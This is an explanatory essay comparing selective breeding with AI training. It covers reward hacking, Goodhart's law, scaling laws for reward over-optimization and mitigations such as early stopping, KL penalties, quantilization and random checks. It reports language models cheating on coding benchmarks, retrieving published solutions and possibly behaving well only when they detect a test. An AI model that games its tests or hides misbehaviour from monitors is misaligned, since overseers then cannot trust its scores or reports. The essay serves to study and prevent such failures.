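Breeders and developers can look for such pressures in advance by asking who or what is removed, by what rule, and which heritable differences affect removal. The answers should include losses that nobody regards as selection. For a language model, these might be answers that score badly in training, documents that a filter rejects, versions that fail a test, and products that customers abandon. Different teams often handle these steps, so each team may know only its own rule.

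Selection depends on the rule people apply in practice. A rice farmer might have claimed to remove weeds, but the rule in practice was to remove plants that did not look like rice. One way to find the rule is to imagine a candidate that lacks the desired quality and ask whether it would survive anyway. An agent that ignores coins survives if the coin is always at the end of the level. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test survives if it can detect every test. The designer can then change the conditions so that such a candidate fails, for instance by moving the coin.

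You can find out whether a difference is heritable by comparing the population before removal, the survivors and the survivors' offspring, as the researchers did in Gorongosa. The offspring should grow up in similar conditions, or a change in the environment may look like inheritance. Anchovies and sardines in the Bay of Biscay both grow more slowly than they used to. *Different mechanisms underpin the decline in growth of anchovies and sardines* links part of the anchovies' decline to fishing that removed fast growers, but attributes the sardines' mainly to their environment. For a model, the equivalent check is whether a trait persists in the next version when both versions get the same hidden instructions and test questions.

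A rule meant to protect a population can also impose selection on it. Anglers on many Canadian rivers have long had to release every large salmon, so they harvest only small ones. The age and size at which salmon mature are partly genetic, so *Past, present and future contributions of evolutionary biology to wildlife forensics* warns that this practice may be artificial selection. To reduce the risk, Quebec manages each river separately and allows anglers to take moderate numbers of both small and large salmon where the population is healthy.

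## Checking whether the objective can be met in an unwanted way

The agent that ran past the moved coin had learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. In other cases the reward itself is flawed, and a candidate can score well without doing what the designer wanted. Many of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which researchers breed simulated creatures or computer code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories, sent in by researchers in the field. The collection shows how these failures happen but not how often, because people sent in the stories for being surprising.

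### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a simple neural network driving the joints. Both the body and the network could change between generations. Sims wanted creatures that crawled or walked, and his fitness function, the formula that scored each candidate, measured average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which carried them further.

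A creature could score well by falling over. A tower 20 metres tall moves its centre about 10 metres sideways when it topples, which averages 1 metre per second over ten seconds. Every small increase in height raises the score, whereas a partly evolved leg may not raise it at all. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation and scoring only the movement after that.

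Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head that kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot up into the air. The new function excluded motionless towers but still rewarded tall bodies. A stricter one would measure the gap between the ground and whichever block is lowest at each moment, which is zero unless the whole creature is off the ground.

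Evolved code can also meet an objective in an unwanted way. GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it and scoring each variant by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. An additional test could require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

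In a fourth experiment, the flaw was the order in which objects appeared. Researchers bred simulated animals to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which was which at random in each generation, so that no animal could inherit the answer. The best animals ignored almost everything they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so an animal could choose correctly by doing the opposite of what had just worked. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

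In each case the search compared candidates by score alone, and the unwanted solution was easier to reach than the intended one. The same collection describes small robots bred to drive towards a light. Many spun their way there instead of steering, because far more settings produce spinning than good steering. But the spinning robots coped better with differences between motors and got stuck in corners less often. An unexpected method is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the designer should reject it only if it fails the goal.

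### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 further stories, mostly from machine learning. It distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, because the two usually need different fixes.

Both kinds occurred in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which teams of agents fight battles. One version of the benchmark rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents stopped attacking, waited for the shields to recover and damaged them again. The flaw was in the reward, and rewarding damage to each shield only once would remove the incentive.

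In other runs, the agents left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's computer player took over and fought competently for them. Rewarding wins was reasonable here, and the researchers fixed the environment by changing what happened at the boundary.

Reward hacking also differs from a side effect, in which a system achieves its goal but causes damage. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that reaches its destination but breaks a vase on the way. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it clears up is reward hacking if it makes new messes to clear, because it earns points without getting the office clean. A designer can discourage the first robot from breaking the vase by adding a penalty for damage, but the second robot needs a different measure of cleanliness, such as the state of the office at the end of the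 day.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

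In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. In a smaller, invented version, the house has two rooms, and the owner values a clean attic at 1 point and a clean kitchen at 2. One possible proxy gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the kitchen, and another does the reverse.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True value | Attic-only reward | Kitchen-only reward |
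|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The attic-only reward is hackable because switching from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1 while lowering the true value from 2 to 1. With the kitchen-only reward, no switch between these four policies both raises the reward and lowers the true value. But it still isn't a good reward, because it gives the robot no reason to clean the attic.

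This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. The true value is x + 2y and the kitchen-only reward is y. If x falls by 0.3 and y rises by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.1, but the true value changes by −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. A trade like this exists whenever the proxy weights the rooms in a different ratio from the owner. The only safe proxies are those with the owner's ratio of 1 to 2, and a useless one that gives the same reward whatever the robot does.

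Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. The same is true if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, because small trades are still available among them, or only policies with almost no randomness.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. A particular proxy may still be hackable, as the attic-only column shows. But a company choosing among 12 finished models can compare all 66 pairs and check whether the score and an independent assessment ever rank a pair differently. Training a language model changes probabilities continuously,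 so it is closer to the case in which almost no proxy is safe. Designers can also shorten the list by removing actions, such as a cleaning robot's ability to earn points by making a mess.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since it counts every reversal, even one that is tiny or that a search is unlikely to reach. The 2021 and 2025 versions of the Net Merit index for dairy cattle are almost certainly hackable by this standard, because they must rank some pairs of bulls in opposite orders. Yet a breeder who used the older version would lose less than 1% of the possible progress. Skalse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which optimizing deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A designer should therefore assume that a proxy is hackable and test whether a search actually reaches the bad trades, which depends partly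 on how strong the search is.

### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking has become common enough in recent language models to interfere with measuring what they can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

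METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
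|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure penalizes the model on tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

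Cheating is easier to detect when no honest solution exists. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. In a made-up example, the instructions ask for a program that adds two numbers, but the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program that follows the instructions fails, so an honest model should score zero, and cheating can be measured without judging the model's intentions. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. These rates may overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. A later section discusses whether learning to cheat also leads to wider misconduct.

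Faulty tests add to the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using a popular set of 500 programming tasks, because the tasks increasingly appeared in models' training data. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The share was probably lower among the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI had selected the 138 because a model had difficulty with them.

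OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects, and some were too strict, too vague or misleading when given to a model. If a developer used such tests as a reward, those that reject correct programs would train the model to guess what the test expects instead of following the instructions.

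Models could also pass some tasks by finding the published solution. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the solution instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the sources of those solutions, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved solutions had accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the solutions.

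### A procedure for checking an objective

Lehman and colleagues advise designers to adopt "an adversarial mindset" and look for ways to exploit their own choices. A designer can start by listing cheap ways to get a good score. The cases above suggest several to try:

- Do nothing, or return something empty or constant, like the motionless tower and the empty list.
- Cause the same rewarded event again and again, as the StarCraft agents did with the shields.
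- Follow a pattern in the tests instead of doing the task, as the animals did when food and poison alternated.
- Push a simulator beyond the range in which it is accurate. In 1997, Robert Feldt bred software to stop aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Some of it applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded a force of zero and gave a perfect score.
- Look successful from where the judge is standing. A robot hand that people were training to grasp objects learned to hover between the object and the camera.

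The designer can build many of these candidates by hand and score them. Checking whether an empty list passes the tests takes a minute. It is most useful to compare each score with that of a clumsy attempt at the intended behaviour, because a search begins with such attempts. If a falling tower averages 1 metre per second and a poor crawler averages 0.1, selection will probably favour the tower long before any creature crawls well.

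The next step is a small search with strong selection. The designer uses a version of the task that takes little compute and runs many rounds of selection on the score alone, with no penalty for moving away from the starting candidates. The aim is to find faults in the objective, so it doesn't matter if the winners are useless. Several independent runs are better than one long run, since an exploit may appear only occasionally, as Krcah's tower did. If an exploit turns up in one run in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, ten runs 35% of the time and 29 runs less than 5% of the time.

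Someone who has not seen the scores should then judge the results against the goal. Careful human assessment takes a lot of work, so the judge can assess only the highest-scoring candidates and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge approves 12 of 20 random candidates but only 3 of the top 20. The score is then least reliable among the top candidates, which are the ones that get selected. Sudden success should be checked just as carefully. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. In another GenProg experiment, every program suddenly scored perfectly because one of them had deleted the files of correct answers.

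The judge also needs information that the criterion lacks. The people training the robot hand saw it from one angle, so a second camera would have exposed the trick, though the researchers instead added visual cues that made depth easier to see. If the candidate is a language model, its own account of its work is a poor source of this information. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to rate each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, considering what the response does and not trusting its comments or explanations. If the developer starts training on the judge's ratings, those ratings become part of the criterion, and the check needs a new judge.

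A small change can fix a flawed objective. Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens in the game Pokémon Red, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept making the screen look new. He raised the amount of change that counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. But a fix can also rule out good solutions. Many simulations of walking robots end the trial when the robot's body drops below a certain height. This saves computing time on robots that have fallen, but a robot that crawled well would fail too.

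After each repair, the designer should score the old exploits again and run new searches, because the new objective may have its own faults. This should continue until several new searches produce nothing that the judges object to. William Punch once helped a group of physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they abandoned the project before reaching that point of repeated clean searches.

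### Faults the check can miss

Twenty clean runs do not prove that an objective is safe. Even an exploit that appears in one run in seven has about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the twenty. A small search may also miss an exploit that a more capable model will find. The results of *ImpossibleBench* make this a serious concern, so a developer should repeat the check with the strongest model available before using the objective in a full training run.

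Some exploits are invisible to a human judge. Researchers trained a program called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into photographs. The maps looked right and the restored photographs were accurate, but the program had stored details of each photograph in the map as faint noise. In one case, black dots on a roof reappeared in the restored photograph, although the map showed plain grey there.

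Other solutions work only under the conditions of the test. Adrian Thompson bred an electronic circuit that perfectly distinguished two signals of different frequencies, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of the particular chip. Testing the circuit on other chips and at other temperatures would reveal this, if the designer thought to vary them.

With language models, a clean result may also mean that the model has learned to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly. It says tests before release can't settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Dharna and colleagues recommend that designers continue to distrust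 an objective even after extensive testing. In practice, this means comparing scores with independent judgements throughout the full run and after release.

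## Setting how strongly to select

A flaw in a criterion does harm only if selection is strong enough to pick out candidates that score well because of the flaw, and stronger selection is more likely to do so. Breeders set the strength by choosing what share of candidates to keep and how many generations to continue. Developers set it by choosing how many answers to compare and how many training steps to run.

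### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

- Regressional: high scores come partly from error, so the winners are usually worse than their scores suggest.
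- Extremal: selection pushes candidates beyond the range in which anyone checked the criterion, and there it no longer tracks the goal.
- Causal: somebody changes the criterion without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them more.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own exploit the criterion, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

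Regressional and extremal failures need nothing but selection, so they are the ones that depend most directly on its strength.

### When harder selection still pays

In the simplest case, the criterion and the goal both follow a bell curve, and the average goal value of the selected candidates is the selection intensity times the correlation between criterion and goal. With a correlation of 0.5, a breeder who keeps the top 10% on the criterion selects at an intensity of 1.76 and gains 0.88 standard deviations of the goal. Keeping only the top 0.1% raises the intensity to 3.37 and the gain to 1.68 standard deviations.

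Stronger selection nearly doubles the gap between score and goal, from 0.88 to about 1.7 standard deviations, but the candidates it picks are still better than those picked by milder selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to overcome, because statistics can correct for it. The correction here is to halve every score, which gives a realistic forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the breeder picks the same candidates.

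The drawback of harder selection in this case is the extra effort. To keep one candidate in a thousand instead of one in ten, the breeder must assess 100 times as many candidates for each one kept, but the gain less than doubles.

### Rare large errors and relationships that bend

Now suppose that faulty scales give one candidate in a thousand an enormous score, whatever its quality. Only one in a hundred of the top-scoring 10% got there through the fault, so the gain from selecting that group barely changes. But the top-scoring 0.1% consists entirely of candidates with faulty scores, who are no better than average.

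Alternatively, the scales may work, but the relationship between score and goal may not be a straight line. If s is the score in standard deviations, suppose the goal averages 0.5s − 0.15(s² − 1). Near the average, a higher score predicts a better result as well as before, but above 1.67 standard deviations it predicts a lower goal value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests that answer length could behave this way. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons people made, a reward model would learn to favour length even beyond the point where it stops helping.

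| Share kept | Intensity | Gain, normal case | Gain, faulty scales | Gain, bent relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.12 |

A breeder who had only ever kept the best 10% would see a worthwhile gain in every case and could not tell which one would fail.

The faulty scales are a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. With such an error, a very high score is far more likely to come from one huge mistake than from an excellent candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually returns the selected candidates' average goal value to that of the whole population. If the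 error's tail is as thin as a bell curve's and the goal has no upper limit, that average keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that for some errors that follow a power law, an especially heavy-tailed pattern, higher scores among the top candidates go with lower goal values.

### Fifty-six generations of chickens

Moderate selection can also change a population greatly if breeders repeat it. In later generations, the Virginia experimenters selected at an average intensity of only about 1.1, assuming each line had about 100 birds of each sex. Yet by generation 40, the heavy line averaged 1,522 grams at 56 days and the light line 181, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. *Dynamics of Small Non-coding RNA Profiles and the Intestinal Microbiome* reports that by generation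 56, males averaged 1,848 grams in the heavy line and 130 in the light line, while females averaged 1,510 and 92. The heavy line had gone from about 8 times the light line's weight to about 15 times.

It is hard to tell whether the heavy line is approaching a limit. The founders averaged 793 grams across the sexes, so the line gained about 18 grams a generation up to generation 40 and about 10 afterwards. But *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* gives 1,412 grams for generation 40, and on that figure the line did not slow. The light line's losses shrank from about 15 grams a generation to about 4, but a bird that weighs little more than 100 grams cannot lose many more. In percentage terms, the decline slowed only from nearly 4% a generation to about 3%.

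The birds' health sets a clearer limit. Light-line chicks that never start to eat leave no offspring, so natural selection counteracts the selection for low weight. Obesity would probably have a similar effect in the heavy line if keepers did not ration the birds' food from the day they weigh them. In both lines, weight, the selection criterion, kept moving in the intended direction after the birds could no longer reliably look after themselves.

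Genetic variation also declines, and it declines faster when fewer animals breed. *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* reports effective population sizes of 32.1 for the heavy line and 38.3 for the light line. Effective population size, Nₑ, is the number of randomly mating animals that would lose variation by chance at the same rate as the actual population. Each generation, chance removes 1/(2Nₑ) of the remaining variation, so by generation 56 chance alone would have left the heavy line with 42% of its original variation and the light line with 48%.

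In 1960 Alan Robertson calculated that, without new mutations, the total response to selection on genes whose effects add up can't exceed 2Nₑ times the response in the first generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size. Breeders must therefore trade speed against the final result. Keeping the best tenth of a flock gives a selection intensity of 1.76 and keeping the best half gives 0.80, so the flock initially improves more than twice as fast when only the best tenth are kept. But keeping half provides five times as many parents, which makes Nₑ about five times as large and raises Robertson's limit by a factor of 5 × 0.80 / 1.76, or about 2.3.

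Most chromosome regions that affect weight in a cross between the Virginia lines seem to contain several linked genes. Exchanges between chromosomes can keep producing better combinations of old variants, which may help explain why the response to selection has lasted so long.

### Measuring over-optimization

In machine learning, over-optimization means pursuing a proxy so far that the real goal suffers. It is hard to measure when the goal is human approval, because people would have to judge a huge number of answers. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They treated the scores from this "gold" model as the truth.

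The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

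To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become and averages this over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

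Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading, and both values differ by method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

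One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore flawed too, and the experiment can't detect harm that its scores don't reflect.

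Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Adding comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

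Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. If the proxy's only flaw were normally distributed error independent of the goal, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score but never fallen.

### Replications and corrections

The 2022 work did not give a formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

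√min(ln M, K)

In this simplified model, the quality of answers that appear in no comparison is effectively unknown, so an optimizer can do no better than find the best answer that does appear. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average, which is selection intensity again. Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches about ln M, and each further gain takes far more data. By the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain over the average by only about 40%.

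Their tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The curve fitted well, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy with error-free labels. A curve in plain ln M fitted that proxy almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. The tests involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training a model by reinforcement learning.

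Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train models that way, with a penalty on distance from the starting model. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, but by the end of training, 41 to 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. More data again helped. When the answer with the highest proxy score was picked from 64, the unmatched share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

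The gold score stayed level even though the models' behaviour changed greatly. Neither of the two proxies could check facts. Models trained on the proxy that favoured confident detail invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97 to 100% of tests, compared with 83 to 95% before. Models trained on the proxy that favoured signs of diligence did not answer 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions, compared with 10 to 21% before, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for larger ones.

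Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

### Stopping early

The easiest way to limit optimization is to stop training near the point where performance on the intended objective peaks. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so developers have to collect independent judgements during training to find it.

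The reinforcement-learning curve gives some idea of how precise the stopping point needs to be. At c times the distance of the peak, the gain is c(1 − ln c) times its maximum. Stopping at half the peak's distance loses 15% of the possible gain and stopping at twice the distance loses 39%, so it is safer to stop too soon than too late. Stopping early can't help if the proxy is misleading from the start. A developer who watches a single gold score could also miss changes like the invented details.

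### Penalizing distance from the starting model

Developers can also penalize the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence, which slows training as the model drifts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this was no better than stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a collapse. The two findings are compatible, since a model that stops drifting never reaches the steep part of the curve.

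The penalty prevents some real improvement, and its right size is hard to know in advance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training without a penalty tied to the starting model. At similar KL divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely, but models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

A small distance does not guarantee a small change in quality either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model trained for legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% on 84 test questions between training steps 15 and 45, while the recorded distance (KL divergence) stayed below 0.01. Training programs often record the average distance per word or word fragment, so the distance for whole answers may have been much larger.

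The penalty fails altogether when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million receives a mistaken score of 1,000. If training makes this answer appear one time in a hundred, the average score rises by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If a still rarer answer scores a million, the same rise can require even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the model becomes no more useful.

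They looked for such tails in two openly available reward models and found mostly bell-shaped scores, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for high-scoring text and found none that would give a large reward at a small distance. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main problem in such reward models, but other sources of reward could have them.

### Sampling from the best fraction

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of candidates, such as the top 1% of a model's ordinary answers, instead of taking the single best one. With a 1% cutoff, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. A disastrous answer that the original model gives once in a million will appear at most once in 10,000, however highly the proxy scores it.

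In the normal case above, choosing from the top 1% gains 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 1.68 for the top 0.1%. With the faulty scales, choosing from the top 1% gains 1.22, while choosing from the top 0.1% gains nothing. The direct method is inefficient because it samples about 100 answers for each one it uses.

The guarantee is weak if bad answers are already common. If selection can multiply a probability by 100, a bad answer that appears once in a thousand times could appear once in ten. The guarantee also covers only one choice. If a model makes three such choices in a row, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. Breeding has the same problem, because each generation starts from the results of the last. The Virginia experimenters bred from a fairly large fraction of each flock and still produced birds far outside the founders' range.

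### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so an error in one model has less influence. Each added model takes more compute, and the benefit depends on whether the models' errors differ.

In the normal case with a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the correlation with the goal to 0.76. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the correlation with the goal would rise only to 0.53. Reward models often share errors, especially when they start from the same pretrained model.

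Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles reduce over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they do not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble did worse than a single reward model. They trained a model on the lower score from two reward models built on different pretrained models, then used separate judge models to compare its answers with the starting model's. The judges chose the trained model's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for training on one reward model. A length penalty gave 60%. Neither reward model could check facts, so combining them could not supply the missing information.

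### Adding independent checks

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human judgements slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' curve similarly implies that dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from four to eight.

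Wang and colleagues instead checked random answers during training. A checked answer received its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. They held the product of the penalty and the probability of a check constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 5% or 20% of answers raised the judges' preference rate from 67% to about 71%, while checking 2% raised it by less than one percentage point. One likely reason is that rare, very large penalties let a few answers dominate each training update.

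Each of their runs produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 5% of them took about 15,000 gold scores. A reward model can produce that many scores quickly, but people would need far longer.

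## Establishing that selection caused a side effect, and correcting it

Regular checks can show that a trait has changed, but not why. A flock may become nervous because the breeder selected for fast growth, because a new farmhand is clumsy, or because the few cocks that bred happened to be nervous. The remedy depends on the cause, since changing the selection criterion would not help if the farmhand were the cause.

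### What a fair test needs

The breeder first needs a record of how common the trait was before selection began, because a fault that nobody noticed until the tenth generation may have been present in the first. Feed, housing and handling also change over the years, so the breeder should keep an unselected control line in the same conditions. Anything that affects both lines equally can't explain a difference between them.

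Chance can still produce a difference in two ways. First, if the breeder examines only a few animals, they may not be typical of their line. Examining more animals solves this problem. Second, a variant can become more or less common because of which animals happen to breed, which is called genetic drift. If one spotted male sires a large share of the next generation, spots become more common in the line itself, so examining more animals doesn't remove the difference.

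Replicate lines help rule out drift, which is why Conover and Munch kept two populations of silversides for each way of harvesting them. If selection has no effect on a trait, a single selected line will still end up above the control half the time, but five separate lines will all do so only about 3% of the time.

Inbreeding can also bring out hidden faults. Many harmful variants are recessive, so they show only in animals that inherit two copies. Relatives often carry the same variants, so mating them produces more animals with two copies, whatever the breeder is selecting for.

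A last test is to compare animals within the selected line. If the same genes affect both traits, animals with more of one should tend to have more of the other. Breeders can also cross the selected line with another and see whether the traits still occur together in the grandchildren.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

Darwin noticed that many domestic species share features such as drooping ears and patchy coats, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness had caused these features, and in 1959 he began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk.

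Lyudmila Trut, who led the work after Belyaev, describes it in *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999). Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when each pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the experimenters sorted them into three classes: those that fled or bit, those that tolerated handling, and those that wagged their tails and whined in a friendly way.

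By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do, so the experimenters added a fourth class for them, the "domesticated elite". These foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80% of the herd.

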